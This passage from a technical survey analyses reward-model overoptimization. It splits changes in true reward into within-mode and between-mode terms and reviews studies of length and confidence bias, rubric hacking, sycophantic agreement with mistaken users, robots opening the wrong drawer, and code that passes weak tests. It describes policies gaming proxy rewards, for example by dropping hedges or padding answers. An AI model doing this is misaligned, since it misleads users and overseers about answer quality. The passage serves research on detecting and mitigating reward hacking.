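| 3 | 98% | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.26 | 4.76 |
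| 4 | 99.7% | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 5.79 |

True reward rises by only 0.016, then falls as the worse mode takes over. It rises again once nearly every answer is of the worse kind, because the only selection left is among those answers. By λ ≈ 3.6 it is back where it started, and at λ = 4 it is 0.21. It would have reached 2 at λ = 4 if the worse mode had stayed at 10%, with the same selection inside each mode.

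The second turning point contradicts a theorem in the same paper by Khalaf and colleagues. They claim that expected true reward has at most one turning point for a broad class of methods that includes this kind of exponential reweighting. Their proof uses a result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as the distribution shifts, but they apply it to a function that also changes with optimization strength. The theorem also assumes that true reward is bounded, but capping it at extreme values would satisfy that condition and barely move either turning point. The error matters in practice because their tuning algorithm looks for a point where the slope is zero. In this example, it could return λ ≈ 1.98, where true reward is lowest.

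The worse mode can take over without true reward ever falling. Since q(1 − q) is at most 0.25, the between-mode term here never falls below −1. If the covariance inside the modes were 1.2 instead of 0.5, true reward would rise at every λ while the worse mode still grew from 10% to nearly all of the responses, and this would not be overoptimization by the usual definition.

### Three remedies applied to the example

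Stopping early keeps the gain of 0.016 and avoids the losses that follow. No limit on λ set before the takeover can keep more than that, because the worse mode grows from the first step. Much stronger optimization eventually reaches a higher true reward, but only with a policy that gives the worse kind of answer almost every time. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robot policies trained on visual rewards, where gentler optimization only slowed the growth of the unwanted behavior.

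Correcting the worse mode's average score works much better. Subtracting 2 from the score of every answer in that mode makes the modes' average proxy rewards equal. The worse mode then stays at 10%, and true reward is 0.5λ. At λ = 2 that is a gain of 1, whereas the uncorrected policy had lost 0.52. Subtracting 4 makes the difference between the modes' average proxy rewards match the difference between their average true rewards. The worse mode then shrinks to 0.2% by λ = 2, and true reward reaches 1.2.

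Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a mode from growing. In this example, their formula gives exactly 2 at every λ. This result depends on the scores being equally spread in both modes. If the proxy variance in the worse mode were 2 instead of 1, the required penalty would be 2 + λ/2, because stronger optimization favors that mode's highest-scoring answers more. Correcting the difference in average score is therefore enough only if the two modes' score distributions are otherwise similar.

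Averaging away independent noise doesn't help here. Suppose half of the proxy variance inside each mode comes from true quality and half from noise, which is consistent with the covariance of 0.5. A perfect ensemble would remove the noise but wouldn't change true reward at any λ, so the early peak would still be 0.016. The policy would reach it after 0.022 nats of KL divergence instead of 0.034.

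So the same proxy responds very differently to the three remedies. But the example was built around a mode that the proxy overrates, and it doesn't show how common such modes are in practice.

### Where out-of-distribution error enters

An error on unfamiliar outputs can contribute to either of the identity's two terms. Overrating strange text contributes to the between-mode term, because strange text is a mode of its own. If the overrated output is a correction ten times longer than any the annotators saw, it is still a correction, and the error contributes to the within-mode term.

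Unlike the other errors, these hardly show up in a sample from the reference policy. Suppose one in a thousand responses is strange text, with an average proxy reward 10 higher and an average true reward 10 lower than the other responses. Strange text then contributes only −0.1 to the covariance at λ = 0, and a sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing none of it. Yet if its proxy rewards vary around their average in the same way as those of the other responses, it makes up half of the policy's output by λ ≈ 0.69.

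If strange text instead makes up one in a million responses, its initial contribution is −0.0001, which is too small to detect in any realistic sample. Strange text still makes up half of the output by λ ≈ 1.38. Making the failure a thousand times rarer divides its initial contribution by a thousand but only doubles the optimization strength needed to reach that halfway point.

Common errors are easier to anticipate because researchers can estimate both terms at a higher λ before any training. To do this, they score a sample of responses from the reference policy and weight each one by e^(λ × proxy). The estimates miss any kind of response that is absent from the sample, because it gets no weight at any λ.

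Collecting more statistics from the reference policy doesn't solve this. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their definition of a correlated proxy to allow arbitrarily large differences from the true reward in situations the reference policy rarely reaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the designer knows the true reward's mean and variance under the reference policy and its correlation with the proxy. These constraints don't restrict the true reward of responses that the reference policy never gives. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the covariance between true reward and reward error using the model's prediction error. The bound includes an extra factor for how much the optimized policy raises the probability of the responses, a ratio that also appears in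 theories of coverage.

The third candidate failure is therefore defined by what can be measured and does not add a third term to the identity. It includes errors from both terms because the proposed remedies, limiting how far the policy moves and lowering uncertain scores, apply to both. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar outputs is gradual, since a larger sample would make some unfamiliar outputs familiar. If the annotators compared outputs from a model other than the reference policy, the reward model may be unreliable even on responses that are common under the reference policy.

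### What the split depends on

The total slope depends only on the policy and the two rewards, but its division into terms also depends on how responses are labeled as modes. The initial slope of 0.14 in the example is entirely within-mode if all responses belong to one mode, and entirely between-mode if each response is its own mode. With the two modes used above, the terms are 0.50 and −0.36.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses the same law to split a covariance in a test of whether models' written reasoning is faithful, and its results show how much the choice of grouping can matter with real data. For the model GLM-5.3, differences between groups accounted for 42.8% of the covariance when the records were grouped by number of operations, but 26.6% when the same records were grouped by the size of what the paper calls oracle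 displacement.

Labels fixed in advance can still be wrong. A useful grouping depends on which answers can replace which others. Luo and colleagues found that whether an unwanted outcome becomes more common depends on how its score compares with the scores of competing outcomes, which differed between their robot tasks.

Actual training only approximates the exact solution. Shapira and colleagues note that reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons and that the policy's capacity and the available compute constrain optimization. Luo and colleagues call exponential reweighting a first-order description of full fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also creates new behavior, while reweighting only changes how often existing responses appear. Neither term therefore reliably predicts the result of a long training run, but researchers can still measure both on samples from the policy during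 training.

Best-of-n follows a different rule, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Let U be the fraction of reference responses that score no higher than a given response. Shapira and colleagues show that, if ties are negligible, best-of-n changes the average of any bounded measure by

n × Cov(measure, U^(n−1))

with the covariance taken under the reference policy. The law of total covariance splits this expression too, although it now describes the whole change from the reference policy and not a slope.

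Best-of-n and the KL-penalized solution can differ greatly in true reward at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. In the two-mode example, best-of-2 raises true reward by 0.10, made up of +0.25 within modes and −0.15 between them. Its KL divergence is 0.19 nats, at which point the KL-penalized solution's true reward has already fallen to 0.01 below the reference policy's. Both methods select about equally well within modes, but the KL-penalized solution puts 23% of its probability on the worse mode, compared with 18% for best-of-2. Best-of-2 can at most double a response's probability, while the KL-penalized solution's weighting factor, e^(λ × proxy), has no upper limit. Best-of-n's gain in true reward shrinks as n grows, and by n = 4 less than half of it remains.

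### Relation to published classifications

No published work appears to state this three-way split. Existing papers use the covariance identity, and several track how a particular kind of response becomes more common. But they do not divide the change in true reward into within-mode and between-mode terms and then separate out the errors that barely show up in reference data.

Other classifications divide the subject differently. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has three categories: refusing harmless requests too often, earning a bonus by mentioning visual details without real grounding, and settling on templates that score well whatever the input. These categories describe what a model does, and one response can fit several. Applying the law of total covariance requires exactly one label per response, so each combination would have to be a separate mode.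 Wang and colleagues distinguish exploiting surface features, such as verbosity, from taking shortcuts that satisfy the evaluator without doing the underlying work. Either could occur within a mode or as a shift between modes.

The mathematics also gives some support to the view that overoptimization is a single phenomenon. Luo and colleagues describe the growth of one unwanted behavior and the classic decline in true reward as two regimes of one continuum, and a single covariance does determine the slope throughout.

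## Exploiting reward errors within one kind of answer

A policy can get worse while giving the same kinds of answer in the same proportions. In the Great Wall example, it may correct the mistake as often as before, but its corrections may become longer, add headings and bullet points, and drop phrases such as "as far as I know". This happens because the reward model scores corrections written this way too highly.

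This error affects the within-mode term of the covariance. Usually it only shrinks the term, so the same amount of optimization raises true reward less. True reward can fall without a shift between modes only if the term turns negative, meaning that higher-scoring corrections are worse on average.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Length is the best-documented case. In the human comparisons that *ODIN* (2024) used to test reward models, annotators preferred the longer response 66% of the time. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 70.1% of pairs, only about four points more than always choosing the longer response would. It agreed 86.8% of the time when they preferred the longer response, but only 39.3% of the time, worse than chance, when they preferred the shorter one.

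Best-of-n can find such errors too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long mathematical answer, with many explicit steps, that reached the wrong result and ignored the required format. It still scored at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. A larger n makes such an answer more likely to be among the samples.

Reward models can also favor confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. Expressing uncertainty in the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. *HARVE* (2026) paired genuine answers with versions altered to exploit reward models. Eight reward models scored the genuine answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. When the alteration removed hedges, however, one model did so in only 21% of pairs and another in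 40%. A policy could therefore raise its reward by deleting hedges from all its answers, including the false ones.

### Checking whether the mix of answers has changed

Within-mode exploitation leaves the mix of modes stable while proxy and true reward come apart inside a mode. To look for this, researchers can label the responses from two checkpoints of a training run by mode, and record each mode's share and average true reward. The change in overall true reward is then exactly the sum, over modes, of

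average share × change in the mode's true reward + average true reward × change in the mode's share

where each average is taken over the two checkpoints. Suppose corrections fall from 90% of responses to 89%, and their average true reward falls from 2 to 1.6, while agreements stay at 0. Overall true reward falls by 0.376, of which 0.358 comes from worse corrections and 0.018 from having fewer of them. If the proxy reward of corrections rose over the same period, this is within-mode exploitation.

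*Rubric Dropout* (2026) already collects most of the necessary data. Every 20 training steps, it grades the policy's responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the gap between their scores and the share of grading criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. Labeling the responses by mode would show in which modes the gap appears.

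### How much of a reward gain was style

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured the contribution of style directly. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. They trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with one of these models, Skywork-1.5B, as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. True reward had almost no room to fall, so this is reward hacking but not overoptimization.

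They then had the trained policy solve problems from the following year's competition and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but accuracy stayed near zero, so this part probably reflects content that the reward model scores as progress but that doesn't lead to correct answers. It is not evidence of better reasoning. The 43% is somewhat uncertain because the comparison did not include reworded solutions from the original policy. However, in a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller model behaves similarly, rewording alone does not explain the drop. A test on ordinary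 solutions would therefore have suggested that style hardly mattered, because the weakness appeared only after optimization.

The figure applies to one reward model. With another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the policy ended up giving the same opening sentence every time, with no mathematics in it, and earned a reward of 1.0. Rewording would not have revealed this shift to a different kind of answer.

### Why errors near the top matter most

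Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. Their theorem concerns the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. They assume that true rewards under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reorders the responses but keeps the same even spread of scores. The KL divergence then depends only on τ, however bad the reordering is. Expected true reward is

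∫ g(u) e^(u/τ) du / (τ(e^(1/τ) − 1))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and g(u) is the true reward of the response with proxy reward u. A response's influence on the result therefore grows exponentially with its proxy reward. At τ = 0.2, or λ = 5, the top-scoring tenth of responses has 40% of the total weight and the bottom half has 8%. At λ = 20, the top tenth has 86%.

The table applies the formula to two faulty proxies. One reverses the order of the better half of the responses and ranks the rest correctly, and the other reverses the worse half. Both have a correlation of 0.75 with true reward under the reference policy, so their curves start with the same slope.

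| λ | KL in nats | True reward, perfect proxy | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Reversing the worse half leaves almost no loss in true reward by λ = 10. Reversing the better half makes true reward follow the familiar rise and fall, eventually returning to 0.5, where it started. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in their simulations. They also found that a proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, even if it misjudges everything else.

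They conclude that ranking high-quality responses accurately is enough. This conclusion depends on the proxy reward being a function of true reward alone. Two equally good answers then always get the same score, which rules out a bonus for length or confidence unrelated to quality. And if the proxy ranks the best tenth correctly, no bad answer can be among the top scores. The long, wrong mathematical answer at the 99.8th percentile violates this condition, as would an agreeing answer that outscored every correction.

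In the earlier two-mode example, suppose the proxy still overrates the worse mode but now ranks answers perfectly within each mode, which raises the within-mode covariance from 0.5 to 1. At λ = 2, true reward has then risen by 0.48 instead of falling by 0.52. But better ranking within the modes doesn't slow the shift between them. The worse mode still grows from 10% to 86% of the responses, and without that shift true reward would have risen by 2.

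*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the theorem for actual training. It analyzes policy gradient methods, which include PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. Errors on responses that score below the policy's starting average usually did no harm, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. But in a training run of fixed length, errors on sufficiently improbable responses also had little effect, because a response's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability. An overrated answer therefore has to be reasonably common, as well as score near the top, to do much harm.

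### Rubrics that separate excellent from good answers

Excellent answers are rare in the reference policy's output, so a reward model trained on that output has few examples to learn from. Answers from stronger models are easy to get, but a reward model may learn those models' stylistic habits instead of what makes the answers good. Zhang and colleagues therefore used rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model, called the verifier, checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

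An ordinary rubric often gives two very good answers the same score. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues score a pool of answers from strong models, take the two best, and ask another language model to identify what distinguishes them and turn that difference into a new or sharper criterion. They then repeat the process with the revised rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until the rubric required answers to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

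They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, with different rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also measured how often each rubric agreed with the final judge on pairs of answers from the stronger model and on pairs from the weaker one. The "good" pairs came from a weaker Gemini model and the "great" pairs from a stronger one.

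| Rubric refined with | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement, stronger pairs | Agreement, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt only) | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

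In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains until late in training. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so agreement below 50% is not worse than chance here, and some of the improvement may come from having fewer ties. The most diverse rubrics produced the best policies despite slightly lower agreement on the stronger pairs, so accuracy near the top does not fully explain the improvement.

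Refinement increases the covariance between true and proxy reward among the best answers. The experiment can't show whether refinement also corrects a preference for the wrong kind of answer, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Gao and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

Later work by some of the same researchers is less encouraging. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak or a strong verifier and checked the results with three frontier models. With the weak verifier on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The types of verifier mistake hardly changed during training, even as the weak verifier made more mistakes. The most common mistake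 was crediting an answer for a two-part criterion when it met only one part.

A better verifier didn't solve the problem. When the three frontier models judged answers to medical questions by the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

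Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is that rubrics mostly reward including content. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but they have a harder time listing every way it could be bloated or subtly false. The evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

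The refinement method might make this worse. In the health rubrics of Zhang and colleagues, the most common refinement, at 16.7%, was to require explicit statements or justifications, while new penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. Their policies also improved on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, but this doesn't rule out padding. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy's HealthBench score kept rising even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

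### Equally good answers with different scores

Accuracy at ranking pairs of answers does not reliably predict how well a reward will work in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, notes that a checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, yet trained better policies. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Discretizing Reward Models* that could apply here. Tests of this kind mostly check whether a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one, and seldom check whether it gives equally good answers equal scores.

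One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave a player who won nothing that year.

Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity and measure it separately from ranking ability. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. Suppose that quality comes in steps, and that each score has an error spread evenly over plus or minus half a step. With ε measured in steps, the two quantities for neighboring quality levels are

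discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

At ε = 0 this reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly, but it never gives two equally good answers the same score. Training algorithms learn from these differences in score. GRPO, for example, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so an answer that scores higher for its style becomes more likely even if the others are just as good.

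An error unrelated to quality acts like the random noise discussed earlier. It leaves the covariance between true and proxy reward unchanged but lowers their correlation. If half the responses are good and half are bad, and errors are spread evenly up to half the gap between them in either direction, the correlation is 0.87. Replacing the scores with two levels, good and bad, raises the correlation to 1, so the policy gains 15% more true reward per unit of distance d early in optimization. The covariance between true reward and the error becomes negative only when the favored feature starts to reduce quality, as when a policy hedges so much that it no longer answers the question.

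Their remedy groups similar scores together without retraining the reward model. It scores each response several times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units (Monte Carlo dropout), and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. Responses whose scores are probably within a set distance go into the same group, and each group gets a whole-number reward based on its rank. For Skywork V1, this raised specificity from 42.4% to 52.5% and lowered discriminative ability from 99.2% to 97.4%. For another model, GRM, it raised specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%.

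In a controlled test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons, 80% of which favored following instructions and 20% of which favored hedging. The policy got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with "possibly". Grouping the scores kept most of the improvement and reduced the hedging.

They also trained policies with four existing reward models and tested them on three benchmarks under two KL penalties. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and they report no significant declines. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per setting, and it can hide failures. In one setting, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run collapsed, but the results varied too much for the decline to count as significant. All the policies started from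 the same 8-billion-parameter model. Grouping lengthened training by about 15%.

Grouping removes only small differences in score. If a reward model scores agreement slightly above correction, the two may end up in the same group, which would also stop the policy from shifting between modes. If it scores agreement far above correction, agreement stays in a higher group and the policy still moves toward it.

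### Removing length from the reward

*ODIN* was an early attempt to remove one unwanted feature, response length, from the reward. Its reward model has two outputs that together predict the annotators' choices. It trains one output to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with length. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output.

This nearly eliminated the relationship between reward and length. Kendall's rank correlation, which is zero for unrelated rankings, fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar answer lengths, human raters preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model. But despite the near-zero correlation, the new reward model still misjudged most pairs in which the better response was shorter. Accuracy on those pairs rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance.

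Newer reward models sometimes make the opposite error and favor short answers. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favored the long versions, but several recent ones, trained on data chosen to discourage verbosity, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. To reduce the bias without retraining, they averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations on long and short correct answers, then removed that component before the model computed a score. In best-of-64 selection on the same kind of problem, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length was not causing most of the errors.

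Both methods reduce the covariance between the score and one chosen feature, but they leave other errors in place. For example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty could make a policy overconfident. Fein and colleagues' method also worked for hedging, but it could not reduce the reward for agreeing with mistaken users without side effects, such as a lower reward for agreeing with users who were right. The effect of length can be removed because length has little to do with whether an answer is correct, whereas whether agreement is right depends on what the user said.

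Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to make that kind of distinction case by case in *RightDiff*. Their reward model is a language model that lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial before choosing the better one. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a reward model, compared with 74.4% for the best other model tested. But Chen and colleagues kept only training examples whose verdict matched the original preference label, so the reward model could still inherit a preference for agreement from those labels and learn to justify it by citing a difference as material.

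## Shifting toward the wrong kind of answer

A policy's answers can get worse overall even if no kind of answer gets worse, because the policy can give the bad kinds more often. In the Great Wall example, the reference policy already agrees with the mistaken user about half the time, so optimizing a reward that favors agreement makes agreement more common without the policy discovering a new exploit. This is clearest with best-of-n, which can only return answers sampled from the reference policy.

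For the KL-penalized solution, the covariance identity gives the speed of the shift. If q is a mode's current share of the responses, then

change in q per unit of λ = q × (mode's average proxy reward − average proxy reward of all responses)

A mode therefore grows whenever it scores above the average response, even if another mode scores higher. Suppose 20% of responses are correct and get a score of 3 from the reward model, 20% agree with the user's mistake and score 2, and 60% are useless and score 0. The average is 1, so the share of responses that agree with the mistake grows at first, from 20% to about 27% by λ = 0.6. It then shrinks because the average rises above 2 as useless answers become rarer and correct ones more common.

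### Agreement with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues use this relation to predict when training makes a model more sycophantic. With only two modes, the model shifts toward the one with the higher average proxy reward, and their starting frequencies limit the size of the shift.

The gap in average score determines only the initial direction of the shift. As λ grows, each mode's highest-scoring answers matter more, and they can reverse the shift. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, so its share rises from 50% to about 71% at λ = 1.3. By λ = 2.25, the few high-scoring corrections have brought that share back to 50%, and it keeps falling as λ increases.

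The gap comes from annotators' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparing two corrections shows which is better, but not how corrections should score relative to agreeing answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer in these mixed pairs. The gap can therefore be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of all comparisons, but the gap is 0.95 × 0.405 − 0.05 × 9.21, or about −0.08.

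Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using factual questions with a misleading push from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

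The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model. As n increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favored agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favored correction. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

The best-of-n result is good evidence for the predicted direction, since the researchers measured the gap on one model's answers and the shift on another's. Agreement itself may not be what earned the higher scores, because the instructions to support the user probably also made the answers warmer and more confident, and the experiment did not control for tone or length. The balanced sets of 64 answers don't show how often a model would agree without instructions, so the experiment tests only the direction of the shift, not its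 size. The PPO comparison covers only one pair of models.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested the same rule with full reinforcement learning and made most of their predictions before training. In their main simulated task, a robot must open the middle of several drawers. It sometimes opens the upper one instead, which they call a wrong-object failure. The reward model, Robometer, takes eight video frames and the instruction as input and outputs a probability of success.

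The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained it with PPO against several rewards and evaluated each resulting policy on 512 attempts. The rewards included the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, which served as the true reward, and a repaired version of Robometer.

| Training reward | Average score, wrong drawer | Average score, all attempts | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong drawer (points) |
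|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | +14.1 | +1.9 |
| Task completion | – | – | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer attempts became clearly more common only under the two reward models that scored them above the average attempt. The runs rewarded for task completion used the same initial policy and training algorithm, so the reward caused the difference. The effect also carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on task completion.

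Training mostly replaced attempts that had accomplished nothing. In a related experiment with a different starting policy, the researchers compared the same 512 starting conditions before and after each of five Robometer runs. Failures other than wrong-object failures became successes in 302 cases and wrong-object failures in 189. Successes became wrong-object failures in only 45 cases.

If the true reward is the success rate, this is not overoptimization, because success rose. The decline in success typical of overoptimization appeared in a smaller experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. With GRPO, training concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, wrong-object failures came to dominate, and success fell in both runs.

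A second task tested whether the rule correctly predicted which settings would be affected. The robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy usually meant not stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would become more common when a similar-looking decoy occupied that position, but not in two other arrangements. After training, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in both of the others.

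The rule predicted the right direction in all nine full fine-tuning experiments across both tasks, and seven of those predictions came before training. Applying it takes some judgment, because the right comparison is with all attempts in the drawer task but with correct stacks in the stacking task. Someone who chose the comparison after seeing the results could make the rule fit almost any result.

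### Why ordinary checks miss the shift

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. The drawer experiment passed both checks.

A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for a reward model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But the 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and the overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

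72/424 × 0.539 + 352/424 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Robometer's scores barely separated successes from wrong-object failures. It still did well overall because most failures were easy to detect. With the other starting policy, it scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), but its overall AUROC, across attempts from before and during training, was still 0.813.

Even breaking scores down by type of failure can mislead if we only check whether successes score higher. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so the order was right. The warning sign was that wrong-object failures scored far above the average of 0.32 for all attempts. Across the smaller drawer experiments that used Robometer, the gap between the wrong-object failures' average score and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with how much those failures grew. The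 AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that growth.

Comparing a mode's average with the overall average takes far fewer attempts than training. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to think of the bad mode beforehand and label the attempts that show it. For a language model, that could mean sampling answers to questions with false premises and marking the answers that endorse the premise.

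### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Errors of this kind also occur when the reward comes from running code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all of a problem's tests every time, so the error doesn't average out over training as random noise would.

Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of these problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and success criteria in advance, and repeated the design with two other small models. A program that passes the original tests but fails the larger set counts as a false positive.

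For the three models, 11.9%, 13.7% and 13.9% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program had only false positives among their passing programs. In those groups, all the positive reinforcement went to programs that the larger test set rejects. These figures overstate the share of bad code because the larger test set also has defects. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model found that 47.6% were really wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In many of the others, the extra tests had rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs.

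The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than those with the larger set of tests. Zhang used the larger set to score both groups on problems outside the training data, and the runs with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a one-sided 95% bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Most of the extra reward therefore came from easier tests, which had little measurable effect on ability.

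#### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

When rewarded errors increase, training may have taught the model new mistakes or made its existing ones more common. To compare these explanations, Zhang sampled from the untrained models on 11 problems with persistent false positives, which are answers that pass the original tests but fail the larger set. On 9 of the problems, the same characteristic wrong output appeared in the untrained models' false positives at least as often as in the trained models'.

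Other evidence also favors selection. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs from the beginning and did not become more common. Sixteen samples per problem from the untrained model predicted which problems would produce them, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problem with the largest persistent error, the 55 programs the audit confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Runs of 800 steps with the two other models showed no rise in false positives either, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a moderate increase.

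The flat share is consistent with the idea that optimization makes a bad mode common. Passing programs all get the same reward, whether they are right or wrong, so the rule predicts that both kinds become more common at the expense of failing programs, while the ratio between them stays the same. Agreeing with a mistaken user, however, can earn more reward than correcting them, and then the ratio of agreement to correction changes.

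These results cover small models, short problems and at most 800 steps. They don't rule out learned exploits in longer tasks, where a model has more ways to interfere with its tests. The robot policies also showed some new behavior after full fine-tuning.

### Why a KL penalty only slows the shift

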